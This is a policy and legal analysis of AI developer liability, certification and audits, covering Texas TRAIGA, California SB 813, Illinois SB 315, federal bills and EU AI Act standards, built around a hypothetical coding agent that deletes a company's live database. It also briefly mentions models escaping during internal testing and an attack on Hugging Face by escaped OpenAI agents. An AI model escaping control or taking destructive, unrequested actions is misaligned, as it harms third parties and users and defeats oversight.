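Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is often cited as a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's framework. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* advises companies that the Act offers a safe harbour for "substantial compliance" with recognised AI risk frameworks. A developer might conclude that following NIST's guidance protects it if a company like PocketOS sues.

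The NIST provision in the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act almost certainly doesn't protect a company from negligence suits. The Act creates no private right to sue, and only the Texas Attorney General can enforce it, as Alston & Bird explain. The law-firm alert *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted* lists the provision among the limits on the Attorney General's enforcement actions. A company that qualifies may avoid civil penalties of up to $200,000 per violation, but if PocketOS sued for negligence in Texas, the ordinary rules on evidence of care would apply.

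The provision may offer only narrow protection even against suits by the state. The alert lists NIST compliance, along with testing, outside feedback and state agency guidelines, as a way a company may discover its own violation. On that reading, a company that follows the framework but discovers no violation may get no benefit from the provision. The Attorney General must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, which may help most companies more than the NIST provision does.

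One Texas rule resembles the next option. A company isn't liable under the Act just because somebody else used its AI system in a prohibited way.

### From all torts to user misuse

Ball's original proposal, in the first Hyperdimensional post on the subject, would have given certified developers a safe harbour from "all tort liability" in the state unless they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, so victims of ordinary carelessness would have had no claim. One reader called full exemption "a bit too extreme" and wanted developers to have a stake in outcomes as well as in following a process.

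Ball's later paper kept the exceptions but limited the safe harbour to harm from users' misuse of a model. Someone who slips while visiting the company's headquarters can still sue, and so can victims of a developer's own use of its models, for example if a model escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents would fall outside the safe harbour for the same reason.

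Ball singles out misuse because of how the law treats other technologies that the economy depends on. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. A power company may be liable if badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody would sue it because a customer used electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks the economy will depend just as much on AI models, and that legislatures and regulators, rather than juries, should deal with their misuse.

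A second argument concerns foreseeability, which negligence law requires. Ball doubts that any use of human-level intelligence would be unforeseeable to the company that built it. He imagines a world in which humans are still basically apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence, and starts selling the water. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything anyone does with intelligence. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball expects an American victim would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

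One weakness of the phone analogy is that a phone line only carries a fraudster's words, while an AI model may write them, pick the victims and place the calls. Another is that phone companies generally have to serve everyone and don't listen in, whereas AI developers can refuse customers, and Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among useful safeguards. The spring-water example also omits that a victim suing for negligence would still have to prove breach and causation.

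Readers had already argued, in an exchange with Ball under another Hyperdimensional post, that a contract can settle who bears a loss between a developer and its customer, but not when the injured person is a bystander who never signed one. One reader thought developers should bear some liability for misuse, especially when the user can't pay. Ball replied that contracts can help with some harms to third parties, and suspected that the cases they can't cover are relatively rare.

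The biggest problem with the misuse shield is that some users can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a penniless hacker uses a certified agent to wipe PocketOS's database. The hacker is liable for $300,000 but can't pay. The developer could pay, but the shield protects it even if a cheap filter would have stopped the attack. If the developer had known about such attacks for months and consciously ignored them, that would probably be reckless, and PocketOS could sue. If the developer had been working on a fix too slowly, that might be only negligent, and PocketOS would get nothing.

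In the original version of the accident, nobody misused the agent, so the shield wouldn't apply. But the developer would have an incentive to argue that giving the agent credentials that could delete live data was itself misuse. A statute would need to distinguish malicious use from a customer's ordinary mistakes, or defendants will try to classify accidents as misuse.

Ball offers two weaker versions. In the first, the shield could cover only incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. By contrast, the shield in Illinois's SB 3444 began at $1 billion. Ball's version makes more sense if the aim is to keep developers careful about catastrophes, though Ball notes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit. In the second version, developers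 could get a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims instead of immunity from some. Ball worries that this would be too weak to attract some developers, and California's rules on presumptions suggest that the worry is justified.

One response to the paper would make the damage limit compulsory and much lower, at two to three times the median of jury awards above $10 million, or roughly $50 million to $70 million. Developers would have to carry insurance, and certifiers would have to post a bond they could lose. The bond could also compensate victims whose attackers can't pay. This repair is useful because it keeps most of the protection Ball wants for developers without leaving PocketOS to collect from the hacker.

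### Full immunity and preemption

Michigan tried giving drug manufacturers nearly full immunity from product liability suits. Under a 1995 law, a manufacturer wasn't liable if the FDA had approved the drug, and if the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the manufacturer's control. The law made exceptions for bribery and for withholding or misrepresenting information that would have changed the FDA's decision.

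The fraud exception turned out to be hard to use. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), a federal appeals court held that patients could rely on the exceptions only if the federal government had found the bribery or fraud. In 2011 a state appeals court applied the shield against Michigan itself, which had sued to recover Medicaid money spent on the painkiller Vioxx. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed a repeal of the shield in December 2023.

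Under a Michigan-style law for AI, PocketOS would lose if the agent had the right certificate when the developer released it. The February reports would help PocketOS only if the developer had a duty to send them to the certifier and hid them. If courts followed *Garcia*, a public body would also have to have discovered the concealment on its own. AI certifiers have no tests as mature as the clinical trials the FDA requires before it approves a drug. Michigan's legislators eventually decided that even FDA approval didn't justify full immunity, which makes full immunity for an AI certificate hard to justify.

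Immunity is easier to defend when victims can get compensation another way. The federal vaccine injury programme compensates people without a tort suit. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of its money reaches victims, compared with roughly half of what tort defendants pay. A legislature could pair immunity for AI developers with a similar fund. PocketOS would then have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but not that anybody was careless.

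Preemption would have much the same effect as immunity, but nationwide. It doesn't always eliminate every claim. *Riegel v. Medtronic* gave approved medical devices strong protection, but patients may still sue under state law for violations of the federal requirements. PocketOS might be able to bring a similar claim if a federal AI standard required developers to fix known dangers within 30 days, but probably not if the standard covered only testing before release.

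### When a missing certificate hurts the developer

Lacking a certificate may count against a developer. Where certification is compulsory, going without it breaks the law, with the consequences for negligence described earlier. Where it is voluntary, a legislature can try to make it count only in developers' favour. Ohio's cybersecurity law, for example, creates no private right to sue, and legislators stated that they did not intend it to set a minimum standard.

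Such a clause can't fully stop plaintiffs from using the standard. PocketOS's lawyers could have an expert testify that careful developers use confirmation steps and that the public standard recommends them. That is an ordinary argument about reasonable care and doesn't depend on the certification statute. If most of the developer's competitors had certificates, the jury would also wonder why this one didn't. BSA, a software trade group, made a related complaint about SB 813 in August 2026. It warned that a voluntary scheme could create "expectations" that companies need a state-designated verifier even where other checks would suit them better.

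California's SB 813 provides that it does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard. The word "solely" leaves room to use non-compliance together with other evidence. An uncertified developer would still have good arguments against liability. It could show that it had equivalent safeguards, or that nothing in the standard concerned deletions. It could also argue that its lack of certification didn't cause the harm, as the New York court reasoned about the chiropractor's lack of a license.

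A failed audit is legally riskier for a developer than no audit. Suppose the developer had applied for certification voluntarily, and the certifier had refused because the agent lacked a confirmation step. PocketOS could demand the report and read it to the jury to show that an expert had described the danger before the accident. A legislature could make failed audits inadmissible so that developers aren't afraid to apply, but this would exclude some of the best evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing.

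### Who is left to sue?

If the certificate protects the developer, PocketOS would look for another defendant, most obviously the companies that made the coding tool and hosted the data. Suppose the jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the toolmaker 40%. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, and where jurors may assign a share to an immune company, PocketOS would recover $120,000 of its $300,000. In a state where one defendant can owe the whole amount, the toolmaker might have to pay the developer's share as well as its own. The first version of SB 813 would have blocked recovery from the toolmaker too, because the defence covered any defendant, including companies that used the certified model.

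The certifier is another possible defendant. Under section 324A of the second Restatement of Torts, a company that undertakes a service it should recognise as necessary to protect other people or their property can be liable for physical harm if it does the work carelessly. The victim must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the company had taken over a duty its client owed the victim, or that the client or the victim relied on the work.

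In the best-known certification case, *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, slipped in them and sued the magazine's publisher. A California appeals court allowed her claim for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, so she would have to prove that it had endorsed the shoes carelessly.

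PocketOS could use *Hanberry* if it had chosen the agent because of the certificate, but a car-rental customer who had never heard of the certifier could not. Section 324A might be more useful, because it is enough that the developer relied on the certifier, for example by skipping a test of its own. The February reports would weaken this claim, though, because the certifier approved the developer in January and could reply that nobody had told it about the deletions.

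A body that writes a weak standard can also be liable, at least in New Jersey. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the state's highest court upheld a verdict against the association, which set standards for blood banks. A patient had contracted HIV from a transfusion, and the association had not required a test that might have screened out the infected blood. The jury held the association 30% responsible. Other courts have refused to hold trade associations liable when the associations only published standards and had no control over the companies that used them. A licensed certifier would have more control, since it could withdraw a developer's certificate.

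Even someone with a good claim against a certifier may not recover much. In Ball's first post the certifiers are non-profits, which could hardly pay for a billion-dollar accident. The original SB 813 may also have protected them. Its defence applied in any suit over harm from a certified model, so a certifier sued for issuing a certificate carelessly could perhaps have relied on that same certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's only penalty for a certifier was losing its designation, and that the Attorney General, who had designated the certifier, was "potentially" the only party left.

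A suit against the Attorney General would probably fail. Section 818.4 of California's Government Code generally protects public bodies from liability for granting a licence, or for not revoking one, when the law leaves that decision to them. The federal government has similar protection for its officials' policy judgements. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), plaintiffs sued over the FAA's certification of a Boeing 707 after an onboard fire killed more than 120 people. The agency had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of inspecting everything, and the Supreme Court held that this choice could not make the government liable.

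The protection does not apply when officials ignore a mandatory rule, because they have no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family proceed with a claim that a federal agency had licensed a polio vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. A federal commission that licensed AI certifiers would therefore be safest from lawsuits if Congress gave it vague instructions. If Congress required it to examine particular test results before granting a licence, and it skipped that step, a victim might have a claim.

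## What have US lawmakers enacted and proposed?

California and Illinois enacted laws in 2026 on outside checks of AI developers. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, while California's SB 813 makes outside checks voluntary. SB 813 would originally have protected certified developers from almost every lawsuit, but the version Governor Newsom signed treats an audit as one piece of evidence among many. Members of Congress have proposed tougher schemes, but none had become law by early December 2026.

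### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep their clients' records. In March 2025, a month after introducing it, Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, replaced its text with a plan for AI certification. The bill has since changed so often that a press report can describe one version correctly and still be wrong about the law. CalMatters has published every version, and the table compares them on the points that affect liability.

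| Version | Who would oversee the certifiers | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Give any defendant an affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | Create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new commission under the Government Operations Agency | Nothing specified |
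| June 2026 | A new commission under the Business and Consumer Services Agency | Nothing specified, though breaking a standard would not create liability by itself |
| July 2026 | The same commission | Count as relevant but not conclusive evidence |
| Signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency, with no commission | Count as relevant but not conclusive evidence |

Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) in the bill, for three years at a time. The Attorney General could reject a certifier's plan but not amend it, and had to designate at least one certifier. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Fathom therefore had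 a stake in the value of a certificate.

The bill's listed supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate it well. The opponents included plaintiffs' lawyers and technology companies, which seldom take the same side on a liability bill.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a company could already tell a court it had followed a good standard. On that view, the new defence would matter most when the certifier's standard was bad. A coalition of consumer and children's groups said that if an armed AI drone accidentally brought down an airliner, its developer would escape liability even if the state had already started to remove the certifier's designation.

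TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as ISO. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and found terms such as "heightened care" too vague. Both groups worried that the bill would exclude industry from the certifying organizations.

In April McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a presumption that contrary evidence could overcome, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. Only developers could use the presumption, whereas the March version also covered companies that used a certified model. The amendments also made clear that certifiers would approve particular models and applications, not whole companies.

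### Why the presumption went

The weaker version got no further in 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, held it in committee on May 23. Its staff had warned that the presumption might encourage people to file claims they otherwise wouldn't. This is odd, because a rule that helps certified defendants gives plaintiffs less reason to sue. The staff also warned, more plausibly, that the presumption could make trials more complicated, with each day in court costing about $10,500.

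McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026. The Senate's floor analysis later that month did not explain the decision. It repeated the old warning about the presumption's cost to the courts, so a reader could easily have thought the provision was still in the bill.

The presumption was most likely dropped because it was losing the bill support and attracting little. Consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for this legal protection to be removed, and the Appropriations Committee had linked it to extra spending. The main business groups had opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity. TechNet still opposed the bill after the change, now complaining that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

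The Senate passed the bill 31–7 on January 27. Neither house held a floor vote on a version that gave certified developers a defence or a presumption.

### The commission that California dropped

The January version replaced the MROs with independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a new state commission would have designated. Each applicant would have had to define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurements to test for it and set target levels. An IVO for coding agents might have proposed a limit of one unrequested deletion in 100,000 tasks. The commission could have revoked an IVO's status if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to check for.

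This was the closest SB 813 came to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, since a certifier could have lost its status because of what its clients' products did. But Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to set the limit, whereas under SB 813 the certifier would have proposed it, and the commission could not have rewritten a weak proposal.

In June McNerney rewrote the bill again so that a seven-member commission would publish the standards itself, in two tiers (minimum compliance and advanced safety). Amendments in July added the clause that makes an audit relevant evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes these amendments to "stakeholder feedback" but does not identify who asked for the clause.

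The bill's supporters had changed by then and included the philanthropic Omidyar Network, several AI safety and children's groups, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. Encode offered to support the bill if the legislature could make some of the appointments. TechNet still opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless McNerney amended it.

The Consumer Attorneys of California were no longer listed as opponents. This is consistent with liability having been their main concern but doesn't prove it, because groups often send new letters when a bill moves to the other house.

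In August, Assembly staff estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars in total, with spending continuing each year. The commission would also have been part of an agency that had opened only on July 1. The California Department of Technology, which has its own duties under SB 53, warned that two state bodies might give companies conflicting advice. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards, most likely because of the cost and overlap, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency.

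According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly approved the slimmer bill 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against. The Senate's last analysis listed Anthropic, Encode and Fathom as supporters and only BSA, the software trade group, as an opponent. Anthropic called the bill a "simple but important step" and wanted later laws to make safeguards compulsory.

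### What the law now requires

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, correctly calls it a voluntary framework, because no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or sell an AI system in California.

The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, which ones qualify and when they lose that status. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider existing standards when deciding who qualifies, but it doesn't have to write its own safety standard.

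California has ended up with something like Ball's proposal for voluntary private governance, but without the protection from lawsuits. A public body chooses competent certifiers, who choose the tests. In the July version, by contrast, a public commission would have decided what counted as safe.

One late amendment changed what an audit covers. On August 24, the bill defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system met state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. By August 26, the definition covered only the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

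The new definition fits a process standard much better than an outcome standard. In the PocketOS suit, such an audit could show that the developer had a procedure for handling users' reports of unwanted deletions. It wouldn't have to measure how often the agent deleted things.

IVOs are meant to fill this gap. Anthropic supported the bill on the understanding that ordinary auditors would examine a company's controls, while IVOs would have the skill to test the models. But the enacted text defines an IVO as an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and doesn't require it to test any particular model. The amount of technical testing will depend on the agency's criteria and what developers agree to pay for.

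### The liability clauses

Section 8898.4 of California's Government Code contains everything the new law provides about liability. It has two rules:

- The law does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard".
- In a suit over harm from AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive.

The first rule stops PocketOS from winning just by proving that the developer failed to meet a standard, though that failure could still support its case.

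The second rule makes the fact of an audit relevant without mentioning the result, so a developer that ignored a bad report could still point to its audit. But PocketOS would ask for the report, and if it warned about deletions, the developer would probably regret raising the audit. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to get audited only if they expect to do well or intend to fix what the auditor finds.

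The clause also does not specify which audit counts. The July version referred to an audit "on the system or model", which suggested the system or model that had caused the harm, but the final text omits those words. A developer could therefore try to rely on an audit of its general controls, or perhaps of an earlier model. A sensible jury would give an audit of the wrong model little weight, but the lawyers may first argue about whether the jury should hear about it.

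The auditor doesn't have to be an IVO either. The clause requires only that the audit follow a standard "identified under this chapter". The chapter directs the agency to identify existing standards while it works out who can be an IVO, but doesn't clearly require an official list. BSA rightly objected to giving undefined "identified standards" a role in lawsuits. A court can't easily decide whether an audit complied if nobody knows which standards the agency has identified. The clause may have little effect until the agency names some, which could take until 2028.

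An audit could matter beyond negligence suits. The clause applies to any action alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, so both Cursor and the company that trained the model could invoke it. It also seems to cover design-defect claims. *Kim v. Toyota* limits how manufacturers can use evidence of industry custom in those cases, but a developer will now argue that the legislature has made audits relevant to them. PocketOS can answer that evidence may be relevant to one issue, such as whether a safer design was feasible, but not to another.

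A judge could still keep a relevant audit from the jury. Section 352 of California's Evidence Code lets judges exclude relevant evidence if the risk of undue prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. In most cases a judge would probably admit the audit, since the legislature specifically mentioned it.

In the imagined PocketOS suit, the jury would weigh the developer's January audit against the February reports, much as it would have before SB 813.

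### AB 1405's register of auditors

McNerney planned SB 813 together with AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry is due by 2029.

AB 1405 governs who may present themselves to the public as a registered auditor, while SB 813 identifies auditors with special expertise in AI risk. The Assembly committee's analyst called them "super-auditors" in describing the June version of SB 813. For a time, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law. McNerney removed that condition in August, so California can start designating IVOs before the registry exists.

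Business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 told the legislature they wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and a duty of confidentiality, and to face legal consequences for negligence or misconduct. They also wanted clear standards that would let companies, shareholders and courts rely on an auditor's report. A registry of auditors can help with the requirements for auditors, but it doesn't provide the standard for AI systems that they need to audit against.

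Registration should have only a modest effect in court, because an auditor's registration status doesn't show whether the agent was safe. A developer could cite its auditor's registration to defend the auditor's competence, and a plaintiff could criticize a developer for choosing an unregistered one. SB 813's evidence clause doesn't require a registered auditor, so an audit by an unregistered firm may still be relevant if it followed an identified standard.

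### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois enacted SB 315 instead of the liability shield in SB 3444. The law covers large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like California's SB 53, it requires them to publish a safety framework, but it also requires them to hire an outside auditor every year.

The Assembly committee's analysis sets out what the auditor must do. The company has to provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor's report must then cover:

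- whether the company has substantially complied with the law
- any material departures from the law's requirements, and the reasons for them
- the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
- the auditor's methods, and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see it, and the company gives the public a high-level summary.

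The audit checks compliance, so a company that promises very little, like the hypothetical Vague AI, could still do well. An auditor might criticise its controls or find that its framework omitted something the law requires. But the law doesn't appear to let the auditor fail a company for accepting too much risk.

The audit reports could still matter a great deal in lawsuits. The committee's summary of SB 315 describes no defence or presumption for a company with a good report, but under ordinary legal principles a good report would be some evidence of care, and a bad one would make it hard for the company to claim ignorance. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that fears a bad report can decline an audit, but large developers in Illinois no longer have that choice.

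Compulsory audits may also make it easier for victims to investigate their cases. A plaintiff who knows that an auditor has examined the company can ask a court to order disclosure of the full report, and then question the auditor. Without an audit, the plaintiff may have to search thousands of internal emails to work out how the company managed risk. Companies may respond by having lawyers supervise their internal reviews to try to keep those documents privileged, but they would struggle to claim privilege for a report that the law requires and that state officials can read.

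### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which borrowed the IVO idea. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and punish IVOs that broke them. It would also publish voluntary security standards for AI systems. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year, and the Center could refer problems to the US Attorney General.

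The draft goes further than Illinois by having an IVO assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer has complied with the Act. Vague AI might comply with the Act and still have its safeguards judged inadequate. But the IVO would need a view of what "adequate" means, and the Center's standards would be voluntary, so private certifiers would do much of the real standard-setting, as they would under Ball's proposal.

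By December, attention had moved to three other proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan sponsors one of them, the revised FRONTIER Act. The table compares the federal proposals with the two state laws.

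| Law or proposal | What a developer must satisfy | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory; certifiers propose their own methods | Auditors, some of them state-designated IVOs | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law's requirements and the developer's own framework | An outside auditor, every year | Law |
| Great American AI Act | The Act's requirements, and an IVO's view of whether its safeguards are adequate | A federally licensed IVO | Discussion draft, not law |
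| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Federal evaluations | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before it releases an advanced model | Federal evaluations | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal requirements, which could include limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft, not law |

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is the proposal most like the FAA's approval of airliners, and it could prompt the biggest dispute over tort claims. A developer sued over an approved model would compare itself to the device maker in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, but that company won because Congress had expressly preempted the claims. According to Transformer, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Without a clear clause about lawsuits, a developer would probably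 be in the same position as the drug company in *Wyeth v. Levine*, which had to defend itself despite close federal regulation.

The FRONTIER Act would give a defendant fewer arguments. Without a binding federal safety standard, a developer can't easily argue that it complied with one or that a state jury's verdict conflicts with one. A plaintiff would also find it harder to prove negligence by showing that the developer broke a federal rule. The government's evaluations might still become important evidence for either side.

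The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as creating new liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious example, since agents running on OpenAI's experimental models harmed a company that wasn't using them. PocketOS would have a weaker claim, because it was using the agent when it lost its database and a court might see it as a user rather than a third party. The rental customers whose bookings were missing when they arrived look more like third parties, although their individual losses would usually be small.

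The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it quickly, companies and the people they harm would depend on state tort law for some time.

### Verification without the shield

American lawmakers seem to be accepting outside verification but rejecting the legal protection that its early supporters wanted with it. In California, the protection shrank from a complete defence to a presumption, and then to a clause about evidence. Illinois legislators left SB 3444 in committee and made audits mandatory. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act combines close inspection with more liability.

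Part of the explanation is that compulsory schemes don't need to offer a reward. Ball's certifiers needed the promise of liability protection to attract clients, whereas a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor regardless. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, so the largest companies are at least willing to accept an audit without protection from lawsuits.

California's scheme is unusual because it is voluntary but has dropped the reward for joining. Fathom expects verified companies to gain a competitive advantage, and the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. That could work for a company selling AI to hospitals or banks, which often ask suppliers for proof of good practice. It seems less likely to persuade a developer that already has more customers than it can serve, or one that suspects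 an auditor would find problems.

Two states are too few to establish a trend, and California's support for verification has limits. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. They had also removed audits from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. As of late August 2026, the state had enacted no mandatory independent audits for AI. California has so far rejected both parts of the original bargain and kept only a way to identify good auditors.

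Legislators still accept some safe harbours, as the cybersecurity laws in Ohio and Utah show. When Ohio's legislature created its defence in 2018, it could list frameworks that companies already used. The original version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers certified as meeting certain standards, but when legislators considered it, those standards had not been written and the certifiers had not been chosen. If the new IVOs develop tests that courts and insurers come to trust, developers will have a better case for asking for a safe harbour again.

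## How do official standards and liability fit together in the European Union?

In the European Union, following an officially recognised safety standard helps a developer much more with regulators than in a lawsuit. Regulators must presume that the developer has met the legal requirements the standard covers, but an injured person can still sue and win. The safety rules and the liability rules come from separate laws. The new liability law applies from 9 December 2026, about a year before the first requirements for high-risk AI do.

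### From a law to a listed standard

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, follows a method that the EU has used for product safety since 1985. Legislators set broad "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to private standards bodies. Article 15 of the Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate. For software that ranks emergency calls, a standard is supposed to specify how many calls the software may misjudge.

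The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the process in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks one or more of Europe's recognised standards bodies to write a standard. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC.
2. A joint committee of experts called JTC 21 writes the draft. Commission officials attend as observers and can't vote.
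3. Outsiders can comment on the draft during a "public enquiry".
4. The Commission checks whether the finished text covers the legal requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Lawyers call a standard written at the Commission's request a harmonised standard. Listing gives it legal force under Article 40 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*). If a high-risk system or general-purpose model conforms to a listed standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them (a presumption of conformity). Developers don't have to use the standard, but those who don't must show compliance another way.

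In the EU, private experts write the standards and the Commission, a public body, approves them. The Commission can reject a draft, but it says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content if the text satisfies the law. It may therefore end up accepting weak drafts, which it tries to avoid by objecting early. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself in some cases, such as when no standards body accepts its request, as Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024) sets out. In February 2026, it had no plans to do so.

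The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could serve as the EU's standard for quality management. It decided that the ISO standard used a different idea of risk and had a different overall aim. The ISO certificate that would probably be produced in the imagined PocketOS suit would therefore give the developer no presumption of conformity in Europe.

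### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Companies were about to face legal requirements without any official standard for meeting them.

In July 2026, lawmakers responded by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the requirements. According to the regulation, the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as ranking emergency calls moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as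 medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers AI providers' quality management systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission listed it on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). The other standards were still in development that month.

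EN 18286 is a process standard, so a company that follows it gets a presumption that it manages quality properly, but not that its software is accurate. This fits awkwardly with the Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards, under which requirements should cover a product's design and properties instead of the company's competence or resources. The AI Act requires a quality management system, so a standard for one was needed, but the emergency-call company still has no official limit on misjudged calls.

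The standards bodies have tried to speed up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments on drafts. The Omnibus also directs the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product laws together.

Consulting people causes some delay, and fining companies for missing a target that nobody had defined would be hard to defend. But the postponement leaves people less protected in the meantime and affects what they can prove in court.

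### Who checks the developer?

For most high-risk uses, the developer checks its own system, even when it follows an official standard. Where the law requires an outside check, a "notified body" does it. These bodies are usually private organisations that a member state has authorised to assess products, so they resemble the licensed certifiers in American proposals.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before release | When the main rules apply |
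|---|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as ranking emergency calls or screening job applicants | The developer | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies listed standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | From 2 August 2028 |
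| General-purpose models | The developer, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Most other systems, probably including a coding agent like PocketOS's | Nobody has to | No high-risk requirements |

For biometric systems, a listed standard creates a presumption of conformity and also lets the developer avoid an outside check. Without a listed standard, the developer has to hire a notified body to do that check, so the missing standards are a particular nuisance for these companies.

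The Omnibus makes clear that putting high-risk AI into a product doesn't automatically require a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law on that product allows it. Using a notified body doesn't guarantee safety, as the French breast implant scandal showed.

### The Code of Practice

No harmonised standards cover general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

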